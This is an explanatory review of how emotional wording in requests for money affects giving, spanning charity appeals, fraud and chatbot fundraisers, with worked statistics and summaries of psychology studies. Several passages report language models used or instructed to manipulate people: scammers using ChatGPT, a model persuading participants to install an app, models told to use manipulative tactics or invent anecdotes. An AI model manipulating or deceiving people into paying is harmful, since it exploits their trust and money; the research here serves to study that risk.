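# Emotional Language from Language Models in Requests for Money: Persuasion, Charity and Fraud

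## Emotional framing, requests for money and measures of compliance

Language models can write a request for money in whatever emotional tone a user asks for, such as hopeful, grieving, affectionate or reproachful. They can also keep up a warm conversation for days before the request comes. Charities can draft appeals this way, and fraudsters already do something similar. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, all 34 scam insiders who answered questions about AI reported using ChatGPT in their daily operations. Studies of whether the emotional wording itself makes people pay are hard to compare because they define emotional messages differently and use different measures of compliance.

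A solicitation is an honest or fraudulent request for money or another contribution. Compliance means doing what the message asks, such as donating, transferring money, clicking a link or installing an app. Emotional framing means wording a message so that it expresses or evokes a feeling without changing the request. Here is one plain request from an imaginary shelter, with four rewritings.

| Version | Text |
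|---|---|
| Plain | Our shelter turned away 40 families last winter. £10 pays for one bed for one night. Please give £10. |
| Hopeful | Last winter we had to turn away 40 families. This winter we can open the door to every one of them. £10 pays for one bed for one night. Please give £10. |
| Grieving | Forty families stood at our door last winter and we sent them back into the cold. We have not stopped mourning that. £10 pays for one bed for one night. Please give £10. |
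| Guilt-inducing | You will sleep in a warm bed tonight. The 40 families we turned away last winter did not. £10 pays for one bed for one night. Please give £10. |
| Statistical | Last winter 200 families applied to our shelter and we turned away 40, or 20%. £10 pays for one bed for one night. Please give £10. |

The versions have the same recipient, sum, use of the money and requested action. They differ in valence, or how positive or negative the feeling is. The guilt-inducing version also makes the reader part of the story, unlike the grieving one. The statistical version adds the number of applicants, 200. If it raised more money than the others, researchers could not tell whether the cooler tone or the extra information was the cause.

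### How an instruction sets the tone

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage one word or word fragment at a time. Whoever runs a chatbot can put instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation for the model to follow in its replies. A single line permitting emotional language is sometimes enough to shape those replies. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked a model for a short post soliciting donations and told it to feel free to use emotionally engaging language but to avoid false claims.

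The prompts in *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) go much further. They created eight versions of Alex, a fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity. They told the pessimistic versions never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death, and the optimistic versions to use only success stories. "Rational" versions argued from statistics and "emotional" ones from personal stories, and every version was allowed to make up realistic data or anecdotes. So the information changed along with the tone, as it does in the statistical shelter appeal, but to a greater extent.

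Genç and colleagues used word counts to test whether the model followed its prompts. Their software, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), sorts the words of a text into psychological categories, such as positive tone, negative tone or anxiety, and reports how often each occurs. They ran ten practice conversations with each version, always typing the same neutral "tell me more", and analysed the resulting 800 replies. Optimism in the prompt and positive overall tone in the replies correlated at 0.99. The model followed other instructions less closely. The prompt told the rational versions to use more articles and prepositions, but they did not, though they did use more numbers. Of the several markers of authority in the prompt, only the use of "I" and "me" clearly shifted.

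A count of emotion words can miss an appeal that evokes a feeling without naming it. The guilt-inducing shelter appeal contains no word for a bad feeling, and its most emotional adjective is "warm".

The other common tool is a manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed the difference the experimenters meant to create. (The term is unrelated to manipulation in the everyday sense of influence that bypasses a person's reasoning.) Genç and colleagues had 193 people chat with one of the eight versions for three minutes and then classify it. Participants correctly told optimistic from pessimistic 88.6% of the time, emotional from rational 73.6%, and authoritative from submissive only 59.1%. When Alex was both pessimistic and rational, fewer than half recognised the rational style. Bad news seems to have come across as emotional even when it was presented with statistics, and a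 reader of the statistical shelter appeal might well react the same way.

O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, presents a long-standing objection to relying on such checks. He imagined an experiment on message length in which participants fail to notice that one message is longer. The messages differ in length whatever readers think, so a survey of readers cannot check the message. It measures a state of mind through which the message might or might not have its effect. On this view, a study needs both the LIWC count, which measures the text, and the 193 classifications, which show how people interpreted it.

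### Whose emotion

Studies of emotional appeals often conflate the emotion the writer expresses, the emotion the message attributes to a victim, and the emotion the reader feels. The shelter's staff express their own emotion when they say that they are mourning. The appeal could instead have described the families as terrified without expressing any emotion of the staff's own, or the reverse. The reader may feel neither emotion, since a grieving appeal can produce pity, irritation or no emotion at all.

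Genç and colleagues used the prompt to fix the attitude that Alex expressed. Participants rated their own emotional state and, separately, the state they ascribed to the cause. They also answered questions about situational empathy, the empathy a person feels for a particular cause at the moment of asking. A further questionnaire covered dispositional empathy, a person's general tendency to empathise.

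Many definitions of an emotional appeal don't separate the message from the reader's reaction to it. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), which analyses donation dialogues, defines an emotional appeal as persuading "by eliciting emotions such as empathy, guilt, anger, or personal involvement". Taken literally, this excludes any appeal that arouses no emotion in the reader. O'Keefe objected to this kind of definition in research on fear. If a strong fear appeal is defined as one that arouses strong fear, then the finding that strong fear appeals persuade means only that messages that frighten people also persuade them, which doesn't tell a writer which sentences to use.

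He found a related gap in work on guilt. Researchers showed that a guilt-inducing message raised guilt and compared its persuasiveness with that of another message, but they commonly did not report whether the people who felt guiltier were the ones who complied, even though they had the data. An emotional appeal works through feeling only if the wording changes the feeling and the feeling changes the payment, and the first can happen without the second.

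Warmth can also build up over many messages. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, participants texted with a human and a language model for seven days, at least fifteen minutes a day with each, believing that both were people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The researchers measured the accumulated warmth with questionnaires on emotional trust, reliability and felt connection. Counting the emotional words in the final request would have missed this warmth, since the request itself could have been plain.

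### The ladder of outcomes

Outcome measures differ at least as much as the messages do. They can be roughly ordered by how much a person gives up by complying.

| Outcome | What the participant does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | Scores the message on a scale | Nothing |
| Stated intention | Says they would give, sign or seek advice | Nothing yet |
| Hypothetical donation | Names a sum of imaginary money | Nothing |
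| Division of a bonus | Splits extra money that the researcher pays | Part of a windfall |
| Sacrifice of promised pay | Gives up money already guaranteed for taking part | Part of their earnings |
| Action | Signs a petition, installs an app | Time, privacy or exposure to risk |
| Loss of own money | Pays from their own account | The sum itself |

The order is not strict. Installing an app can be less painful than giving up three dollars, but it ranks higher mainly because a real scam requires the victim to do it.

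Ratings are easy to collect and sensitive to differences between texts. Caffier and colleagues asked readers how far they agreed that a post was convincing, gave a compelling reason to donate and made them want to donate. Such ratings can show which of two texts people think better of, but not whether anyone would give money. The paper contrasts the "cheap talk" of expressing an attitude with the cost of giving. In the same experiment, participants therefore also pressed like or dislike and divided a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities.

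Stated intentions are only a slightly stronger measure of compliance. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call them in-principle commitments. After a conversation about investing, for instance, participants are asked whether they would like to discuss the strategy with a professional adviser, but those who say yes don't have to do anything at that moment. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, set a stricter standard for petitions. They counted only people who said they were willing to sign and then went to a separate page, entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

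A common concern about hypothetical donations is that people overstate how much they would give. In *Compassion Fade*, 208 students at a Swedish university read about one or two children in need, circled a hypothetical donation of up to 70 crowns, and separately rated how they felt about donating. *Individual Determinants of Hypothetical Bias in Charitable Giving* tested this concern directly with 1,650 people in the United States, who tended to offer a refugee charity more in a hypothetical future donation than in an immediate real one. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on 131 studies of this bias.

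An experiment on wording can still measure the effect of the wording correctly when its averages are inflated, though. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) showed that the measured effect is biased only if the difference between the two messages changes when the money becomes real. Suppose people pledge an imaginary €5 after a plain appeal and €6 after an emotional one, but really give €2 and €3. The imaginary averages are far too high, but the €1 effect of the wording is correct. Now suppose the imaginary pledges are €3 and €5, while real giving is €4 after both appeals. A conventional test would find no hypothetical bias because the overall average is €4 either way, but the experiment with imaginary money would show a €2 effect that does not exist.

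Small real sums may not fix this by themselves. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), 1,195 people decided how to split money with someone else, and their generosity did not differ significantly between a real £1 and an imaginary one. In a replication with 308 people, using a real £5 instead of an imaginary one made participants more selfish. In a further study of 299 people, many who read standard instructions for a hypothetical payment still expected to receive real money. Some hypothetical results may therefore resemble real ones because participants thought the money was real.

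Studies in this field commonly measure giving by asking participants to divide a bonus. The bonus is real money, but it comes from the researcher, and participants have held it for a few minutes at most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which set a language model against professional fundraisers, measured giving out of a £1 bonus. The options for splitting the money strongly affect what a study can measure. Genç and colleagues gave each participant a virtual €10 to divide between Alex's charity and one that the participant had already named as a favourite, with no option to keep any of it. This design can reveal a shift in preference between two charities, but it reveals very little about willingness to give money up.

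Giving away promised pay is closer to a loss, since the participant already counts on it. In one task, Akbulut and colleagues let American participants donate any share of a guaranteed $3 bonus, in steps of 10%, to a civic organisation whose aims matched their view. The organisation was fictitious, but participants did not know that when they chose. Promised pay of this kind differs little from an ordinary bonus, and the amounts are still small.

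Measures based on actions, such as installing an app, capture whether people do what another party says without a clear benefit to themselves, which measures based on money leave out. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 46% of participants installed the app when the language model asked, compared with 18% when the human partner asked. The researchers chose this task because fraudsters persuade victims to install fake investment platforms. Installing the app corresponds to the step before payment, so the result does not show that participants would have paid.

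Only field experiments measure whether people give their own money, and they do so only for honest solicitations. *No Substitute for the Real Thing* tested fundraising appeals on a nonprofit's previous donors. Economic theory and the experts consulted for the study both predicted that an appeal crediting donors for matched funds would raise more, but it did significantly worse. Fraud cannot be tested this way because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, experimenters cannot defensibly inflict real harm on participants. Evidence about losses to fraud therefore has to come from sources other than experiments.

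Studies disagree on whether a message's effects on attitudes and intentions predict its effect on behaviour. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for all three outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues found only weak correlations for conversations with language models. The effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it correlated at 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in their first experiment, and at 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in their second.

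That contrast is less stark than it looks, because fifteen points are very few for a correlation. The 95% interval around 0.05 runs from roughly −0.47 to 0.55, so there could still be a moderate link, and with eight points the interval is wider still. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, a language model's advantage in ratings is only weak evidence about how much money people would give, which has to be measured directly.

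Even for the same kind of compliance, results can depend on whether a study measures the decision to give or the amount given. In the roughly one thousand donation dialogues of *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter* (2026), people who wrote more positively were more likely to give, but among those who gave, sentiment had almost no linear correlation with the amount (0.03). Donation amounts can also be highly skewed. The 300 conversations in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* had a median donation of $0.25 and a mean of $39.74, so a minority of very large entries accounted for almost all of the average.

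### Effect size, odds ratio and sample size

To compare a rating on a seven-point scale with a gift in euros, researchers need a common unit. The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose readers of the grieving appeal give €5.40 on average and readers of the plain one give €5.00, with a standard deviation of €2. Then d = 0.40 / 2 = 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. If donations in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the grieving appeal would give more than a randomly chosen reader of the plain one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

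Yes-or-no outcomes need a different measure, the odds ratio. The odds of donating are the number of people who donated divided by the number who did not. If 20 people in 100 donate, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 10 in 100 donate, they are 10/90, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.25, although the share of donors is only twice as large. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Any other odds ratio is further from 1 than the corresponding ratio of shares, and the gap grows as the outcome becomes more common.

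In the investment task of Akbulut and colleagues, participants could stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. Among those who had talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, 713 staked money and 431 did not, odds of 1.65. Among those who had only read information cards, 531 did and 489 did not, odds of 1.09. The odds ratio is 1.52. Since 62% of the first group staked money and 52% of the second did, the people who talked to the model were about 20% more likely to stake money, not 52% more likely, as the odds ratio could be misread to mean.

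How many participants does it take to find an effect of a given size? Two conventions fix the answer. A 5% significance level means that, if the wording does nothing, the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that, if the effect is real, the test detects it four times in five. The normal distribution turns these into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and for two groups of equal size

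n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

For d = 0.5 this gives 63 people per group, for d = 0.2 about 392, and for d = 0.1 1,570. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample, so subtle effects of wording take very large samples to measure. Designs in which each person sees several messages need fewer people, because differences in generosity between participants then cancel out. Caffier and colleagues used such a design, in which every participant read six posts.

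The same formula can also give the smallest effect that a sample of a given size can reliably detect. Genç and colleagues planned for a medium-sized effect and recruited 360 people for eight versions of Alex, or about 45 per version. A comparison of any two versions has 80% power only if d is at least about 0.59. Pooling the versions into optimistic and pessimistic groups of 180 people each lowers that threshold to about 0.30. If the true effect of pessimism on donations were 0.2, the pooled comparison would miss it slightly more than half the time.

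A null result from a small study does not show that there is no effect. With 45 people per group and a true effect of d = 0.2, the test would be significant only about 16% of the time. Even if the study observed a difference of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.41, which includes effects large enough to matter to a fundraiser.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) tested whether AI agents obtain more money from other AI agents when they plead for one individual or for a group. The instructions changed the messages as intended, with a named protagonist appearing in 79.9% of those written for an individual and 43.5% of those written for a group. The agents obtained 19.8% of the available money when pleading for an individual and 22.0% when pleading for a group, a difference that was not significant (d = −0.07). This null result is informative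 because an equivalence test ruled out effects larger than 0.2 in either direction, and few null results in this area have such precise limits. However, the givers were language models, so the finding is not evidence about human donors.

Small samples also exaggerate positive results. With 45 people per group, only an observed d of about 0.41 or more reaches significance, so a true effect of 0.2 will look at least twice as large if it reaches significance at all. The comparison of 46% with 18% in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* rests on 22 people. Each of them met both partners, which helps, but the true gap could be much smaller than 28 points.

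## Why an emotional request might raise giving, and why it might fail

Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways an emotional request could lead to a donation. Most imply that the grieving shelter appeal will raise more than the plain one, but they differ on when that advantage should disappear, for example when the reader can easily look away or doubts that the grief is real. Most of the evidence comes from appeals that people wrote.

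### Sympathy, distress and guilt

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson argued that people often help out of empathic concern, meaning sympathy and compassion for someone in need. On his account, a reader of the shelter appeal imagines what the families are going through, feels for them, and then wants them to be better off for their own sake. On the rival account, people help to relieve the distress they feel when they see others suffer. Dickert (2008), in *Two Routes to the Perception of Need*, likewise distinguished feelings focused on others, such as sympathy, from feelings focused on the self, which lead people to help so that they stop feeling bad.

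Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), in *Is Empathic Concern a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, tested whether people help out of sympathy or to relieve their own distress by varying how easily they could leave. In the study, 44 women watched another student, Elaine, appear to receive electric shocks, and were asked whether they would take her place. Some could leave after two of the ten rounds, while others expected to watch all ten. When the researchers had described Elaine as unlike the participant, 64% volunteered if leaving was hard and 18% if it was easy. When they had described her as similar, to raise empathy, 82% volunteered if leaving was hard and 91% if it was easy. Each percentage is based on only 11 people, but the pattern matches Batson's prediction that people who were merely upset would tend to leave if they could, while those who sympathised would stay and help. Almost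 every written request is easy to leave, since the reader can close the email.

Guilt is one of the self-focused motives. Cialdini, Darby and Vincent (1973), in *Transgression and Altruism*, found that people who had harmed someone, or had seen it happen, were more willing to help afterwards, unless they received money or praise in between. If guilt works this way, the guilt-inducing shelter appeal should have little effect on a reader who has just had good news. It should also fail when the reader finds an easier way to feel better than giving £10, such as deciding that the shelter wastes money.

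A bad mood doesn't always make people more generous, though. In *The effects of induced emotions on environmental preferences and behavior* (Ibanez and Roussel, 2021), 209 people in Montpellier read and wrote about an imagined situation that was happy, proud, sad, shameful or neutral. Each then divided €10 between themselves and an environmental charity. The neutral group gave €3.69 on average, the sad group €2.29 and the ashamed group €2.57. The averages were lower mainly because fewer people gave €5 or more, not because more people gave nothing.

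These differences are shaky. The gap between sadness and the neutral script had a p-value of 0.04 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.13 after. The sadness also had nothing to do with the charity, because Ibanez and Roussel deliberately kept the environment out of their scripts. The result therefore counts against the idea that any sad person will give to cheer up, but it is weaker evidence about appeals in which the sadness concerns the people the money would help.

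### The pleasure of giving

James Andreoni, an economist, gave the pleasure of giving a precise form in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In his model a donor's satisfaction is

U = U(x, G, g)

where x is what the donor spends on themselves, G is the total that everyone gives to the cause, and g is the donor's own gift. A pure altruist cares only about x and G. Someone who feels a "warm glow" also cares about g, so their own £10 pleases them in a way that a stranger's £10 does not.

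Suppose a donor plans to give the shelter £30, and then the government taxes that donor £10 and passes it to the shelter. A pure altruist now gives £20, because that leaves the shelter's income and the donor's own spending as the donor had planned. A donor who gets a warm glow from giving gives more than £20, because paying the tax doesn't feel like giving.

Warm glow gives fundraisers a reason to use wording that makes readers feel good about giving, such as the hopeful appeal's promise to open the door to every family. It also implies that some donors won't look closely at how many beds their money buys. *Eight Mechanisms, Seventeen Years Later* (Bekkers, 2024) is a preliminary review of replications in research on giving. In that review, findings about psychological benefits to the donor tended to replicate better than findings about altruism or awareness of need. These categories are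 broad, however, and the review does not isolate emotional wording.

Making people happy before a request may not lead them to give more. Köbrich Leon and Schobin (2023), in *Get the happiness out*, tested this with 1,008 visitors to a German crowdfunding site for environmental projects. The visitors earned €5 for a survey and could give all of it to the site, give all of it to another environmental organisation, or keep it as a voucher. Before choosing, some recalled or wrote about a happy event, looked at a picture of smiling children, or did both. These exercises raised reported happiness in a separate group of 403 people. Among the 1,008 visitors, they lowered the share who kept the money by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

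Most visitors gave even without the exercises, so there was little room to raise giving. The exercises may instead have changed who received the money. People who wrote to the site about a happy event were 11.9 percentage points more likely to choose the site and 9.4 points less likely to choose the other organisation, but this shift was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. If the shift is real, sharing a feeling with someone directs money towards them without making people more generous overall. That would still help a charity competing with others for donations.

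### One named victim

The best-known experiments on emotional appeals concern a seven-year-old girl called Rokia. For *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to complete a survey, then gave them a letter asking them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version listed facts, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. The other showed a photograph of Rokia and described her poverty. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the facts. This tendency to give more to a specific person than to people described by statistics is called the identifiable victim effect.

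Small and colleagues explained this with two modes of thought. A specific, vivid person sets off a quick emotional reaction, while numbers lead people to calculate, which produces little sympathy. If so, making people think harder should lower gifts to Rokia without raising gifts to the statistical victims. They tested this prediction in three ways.

| What they changed | Gift to Rokia without the change | Gift to Rokia with it |
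|---|---|---|
| Explained the identifiable victim effect first | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Added the statistics to Rokia's letter | $2.38 | $1.43 |
| Set arithmetic problems first, instead of questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.19 |

Neither the explanation nor the arithmetic had a significant effect on gifts to statistical victims. On this account, a fundraiser who adds impressive figures to a moving story may raise less money.

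Another possible reason is that Rokia is one victim out of one, so a gift seems to solve the whole problem, whereas $5 seems to do very little for three million children. The arithmetic problems helped to test this explanation, since doing arithmetic should not change how large the problem looks. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, proposed that identifying a victim and changing the number of victims work through different mental processes.

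The evidence that sympathy caused the larger gifts was weak from the start. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the facts. Small and colleagues pointed instead to the correlation between feelings and gifts, which was 0.55 among people who read the ordinary letter about Rokia and between 0.33 and 0.39 in the other three groups. With about 30 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

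### Later tests of the identifiable victim effect

Maier and colleagues repeated two of the Rokia experiments with hypothetical donations and found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. At the upper end of the replication's 95% interval, the type of victim explained 0.3% of the variation in donations, equivalent to a d of about 0.11. The first Rokia experiment implied a d of nearly 0.9.

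Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 earlier results, which had a pooled correlation of about 0.05. When they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the estimate fell to 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this adjustment method can pull real effects towards zero, so an estimate near zero does not by itself show that there is no effect. This criticism doesn't apply to the failed replication, which doesn't depend on the method.

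The replication can reasonably be criticized for using imaginary money, but the effect has also failed in tests outside the laboratory. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a working paper in which Bekkers and colleagues gathered replications of charitable giving research. About 60% reached the same conclusion as the original study. The identifiable victim effect failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Asking people directly, face to face or aloud, reliably raised more money.

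*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several studies in which a picture or description of one child produced stronger emotions but no greater willingness to donate. In one study, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer moved people more than a description of the hospital's work but lowered their willingness to donate. The paper also reports that "unit asking", in which people first say how much they would give to help one child and then how much for the whole group, raised willingness to donate without raising emotion. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that appeals raise giving mainly through emotion.

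The effect may still exist under narrower conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it’s not too sad*, found that people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a positive mood did not. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals showing one victim and appeals showing many, but it suggests that less analytical readers may respond more to a single victim. A writer who doesn't know the reader's mood or habits of thought can't make much use of either possibility.

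### Emotion as information

A reader can also respond to an expressed emotion without sharing it. Gerben van Kleef, a social psychologist, proposed in *How Emotions Regulate Social Life* (2009) that people may react to someone else's emotion with feelings of their own, but may also draw conclusions from it. Worry suggests that a person needs something, and guilt suggests that they think they owe something.

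Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2006), in *Supplication and Appeasement in Conflict and Negotiation*, found that negotiators conceded more to an opponent who expressed disappointment or worry than to one who expressed guilt or regret, though they formed a better impression of the guilty or regretful opponent. A shelter that writes "we should have planned for this winter" might therefore make donors like it more without raising more money. Saying that it is worried about next week would signal need more strongly.

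If the emotion works as information, it has to be believable. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations*, found that people demanded more from a negotiator who faked anger than from one who showed no emotion, because they trusted the angry one less. Bargaining is not charity, but the same reasoning applies to a fundraiser's grief. A reader who thinks the grief is fake learns nothing from it about the families and thinks less of the fundraiser. The problem is worse when the writer is an AI that claims to have feelings.

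### Feeling and careful thought

Unlike the Rokia experiments, the most influential account of persuasion doesn't set feeling against deliberation. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (1986) describes two routes to a changed attitude. On the central route, people who care about the subject and have time to think weigh the arguments. On the peripheral route, people who lack the motivation or opportunity to weigh them rely on simple cues, such as an attractive speaker. Attitudes formed on the central route tend to last longer and predict behaviour better.

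In the model, emotion can work through the peripheral route, as when a pleasant feeling serves as a simple cue, but it can also affect how much a person thinks and which thoughts come to mind. In *Positive Mood and Persuasion* (1993), Petty, Schumann and colleagues found that a good mood improved attitudes whether or not people were thinking hard. The effect was direct when they weren't, and came from more favourable thoughts about the message when they were. An appeal that expresses grief could also lead someone to read the shelter's accounts more carefully, and a strong case for giving would then make the appeal more persuasive.

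Thinking can also produce sympathy that a first reaction lacks. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged whether patients with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When they were free to think, political liberals gave as much help to patients they blamed for their illness as to others, but they helped the blamed patients less when a second task occupied their minds.

Reasons may matter more than urging in donation requests too. In *Moral suasion and charitable giving* (Balafoutas and Rezaei, 2022), 2,426 Americans chose either to keep $3 or to keep $2 and have UNICEF receive $3. Before choosing, each saw a message from another participant. After a message that called helping the needy everyone's duty, 49.6% donated, compared with 41.7% after an empty message. A bare instruction to donate had no significant effect. The duty result (p = 0.026) would not remain significant after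 a strict correction for the five messages tested, so the advantage of giving a reason is only suggestive. The duty message was also a moral appeal that contained no story or expression of feeling.

### Pressure, suspicion and avoidance

An emotional appeal can also provoke resistance. Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966) holds that people who feel they are losing their freedom to choose want to take it back, often by doing the opposite of what was asked. The guilt-inducing shelter appeal risks this when it mentions the reader's own warm bed. In *Guilt Appeals in Advertising*, Coulter and Pinto (1995) showed working mothers advertisements with guilt appeals of different strengths. The moderate versions made them feel guiltier than the strong versions did, and the strong versions made them angry. Instruction alone may be too mild to provoke resistance, since donations in Balafoutas and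 Rezaei's experiment were no lower with the bare message than with the empty one.

People can become suspicious of an appeal without feeling pressured by it. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that people learn how persuaders operate. When they recognise a tactic, the message's meaning changes for them. They see a photograph of a hungry child as evidence of what the fundraiser expects to work rather than as evidence of hunger. An emotional style should then become less persuasive as people see more of it, which is a particular risk for cheap, mass-produced appeals.

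Other people avoid the request. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, stationed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket. Some rang in silence and others said "please give". The spoken request raised donations sharply, but it also led many shoppers to use another door when one had no bell ringer. Köbrich Leon and Schobin attribute the avoidance to the guilt people expect to feel if they refuse. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, used flyers to tell households when a fundraiser would visit. The flyer cut the share who opened the door by 9% to 25%.

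Most experiments on wording can't detect this loss because their participants have already agreed to read the appeal. Suppose an emotional email raises the average gift per reader by 20%, but a quarter of the charity's readers stop opening its emails. Income then falls by 10% (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90), although an experiment would correctly show a 20% gain per reader.

### Strong emotion and fraud

Fraudsters may exploit sympathy just as charities do, as the Stanford Center on Longevity notes in its summary of *Can Insight Breed Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2005). But many scams appeal to what victims want or fear for themselves. Someone about to hand over their savings has good reason to think carefully, so Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that they will examine the details closely. Yet victims miss warning signs that look obvious afterwards. Langenderfer and Shimp (2001) started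 from this puzzle in *Consumer Vulnerability to Scams, Swindles, and Fraud*.

Their answer was visceral influence, the pull of a strong drive or emotion such as greed, fear or the longing for love. A promise arouses the desire, which narrows attention to the reward. The victim may then think hard about the reward and how to get it, rather than about whether the offer is genuine. The pull grows as the reward seems closer and more vivid, which would explain why scams often come with deadlines. The ordinary model still applies to calmer people, and careful thought gives them some protection. The paper was theoretical and did not include an experiment to test the whole sequence.

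Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2018), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, randomly assigned people aged 30 to 40 and 65 to 85 to a laboratory task designed to produce excited positive emotion, agitated negative emotion or low arousal. Participants then responded to misleading advertisements. Both kinds of strong emotion raised their stated intention to buy, and the increase did not differ significantly between the age groups. If arousal matters more than whether the emotion is pleasant, an exciting investment offer and a frightening call from a fake bank could make people vulnerable in the same way.

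The increase appeared among participants who showed the emotion the task was meant to produce. That restriction weakens the causal claim, because people who react strongly to a laboratory task may also respond differently to advertisements. The study also measured intentions rather than payments. Still, the result doesn't conflict with the finding that sad people in Montpellier gave smaller amounts, because sadness usually involves low arousal and those people were giving money away rather than buying something for themselves.

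### What would count for and against each mechanism

| Mechanism | Supporting observation | Contrary observation |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | Sympathetic readers give even when leaving is easy | They give only when leaving is hard |
| Relief of distress or guilt | Giving falls if something else lifts the reader's mood first | The change of mood makes no difference |
| Warm glow | A £1 tax passed to the charity reduces the donor's gift by less than £1 | The gift falls by the full £1 |
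| Identifiable victim | A named victim raises both sympathy and real gifts in large samples | Sympathy rises but gifts don't |
| Emotion as information | Signs of worry raise estimates of need, and gifts with them, even in unmoved readers | Gifts rise only among readers who feel the emotion themselves |
| Emotion that prompts careful thought | An emotional appeal gains more from strong reasons than a plain one does | Strong and weak reasons work equally well in the emotional appeal |
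| Resistance to pressure | A forceful appeal causes anger and raises less than a mild one | The forceful appeal raises as much or more |
| Recognition of a tactic | Pointing out the tactic beforehand lowers giving | Giving stays the same |
| Avoidance | Fewer people open a message that they expect to be distressing | Just as many people open it |
| Doubt about sincerity | The same words raise less when readers think the feeling is fake | Readers' beliefs about the feeling make no difference |
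| Visceral influence | Aroused people overlook warning signs that calm people notice, and then pay | Aroused people notice just as many warning signs |

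## Charity chatbots given different emotional styles

Two experiments at Delft University of Technology tested whether a fundraising chatbot's emotional style affects how much people give. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) compared an optimistic chatbot with a pessimistic one. People trusted the optimistic one more and gave slightly more after talking to it. In the second experiment, *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç and colleagues found that people trusted pessimistic versions less but gave slightly more after talking to them. Both differences in giving were small enough to be due to chance.

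The two experiments shared most of their design. Genç and colleagues recruited people in the EU and UK who had given to charity before. Each participant chatted for three minutes with "Alex", a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which asked for money for a wildlife charity. The charity was fictional, so nobody had an opinion of it beforehand. Participants then answered two questions about imaginary money. The first was how much of a spare €10 they would give to Alex's charity, and the second was how they would divide another €10 between that charity and their own favourite. The main results concern the first question, in which people could keep whatever they didn't give.

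### Optimism, pessimism and a polar bear

The 2025 experiment had 344 participants. The optimistic Alex stressed hope and the good the charity could do, while the pessimistic Alex stressed the dire state of wildlife and what would happen without donations. Before the chat, a third of participants saw an AI-generated picture of a healthy polar bear playing with two cubs on clean snow. Another third saw a starving bear and cubs among rubbish and melting mud, and the rest saw no picture. In a separate test with 50 people, the happy picture scored 8.79 for pleasantness on a nine-point scale and the distressing one 1.65.

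People gave an average of €5.42 to the optimistic Alex and €4.82 to the pessimistic one (p = 0.08). The average gifts in the six groups, calculated from the paper's regression, were as follows.

| Picture | Optimistic Alex | Pessimistic Alex |
|---|---|---|
| None | €6.27 | €5.27 |
| Happy | €5.24 | €5.12 |
| Distressing | €4.76 | €4.07 |

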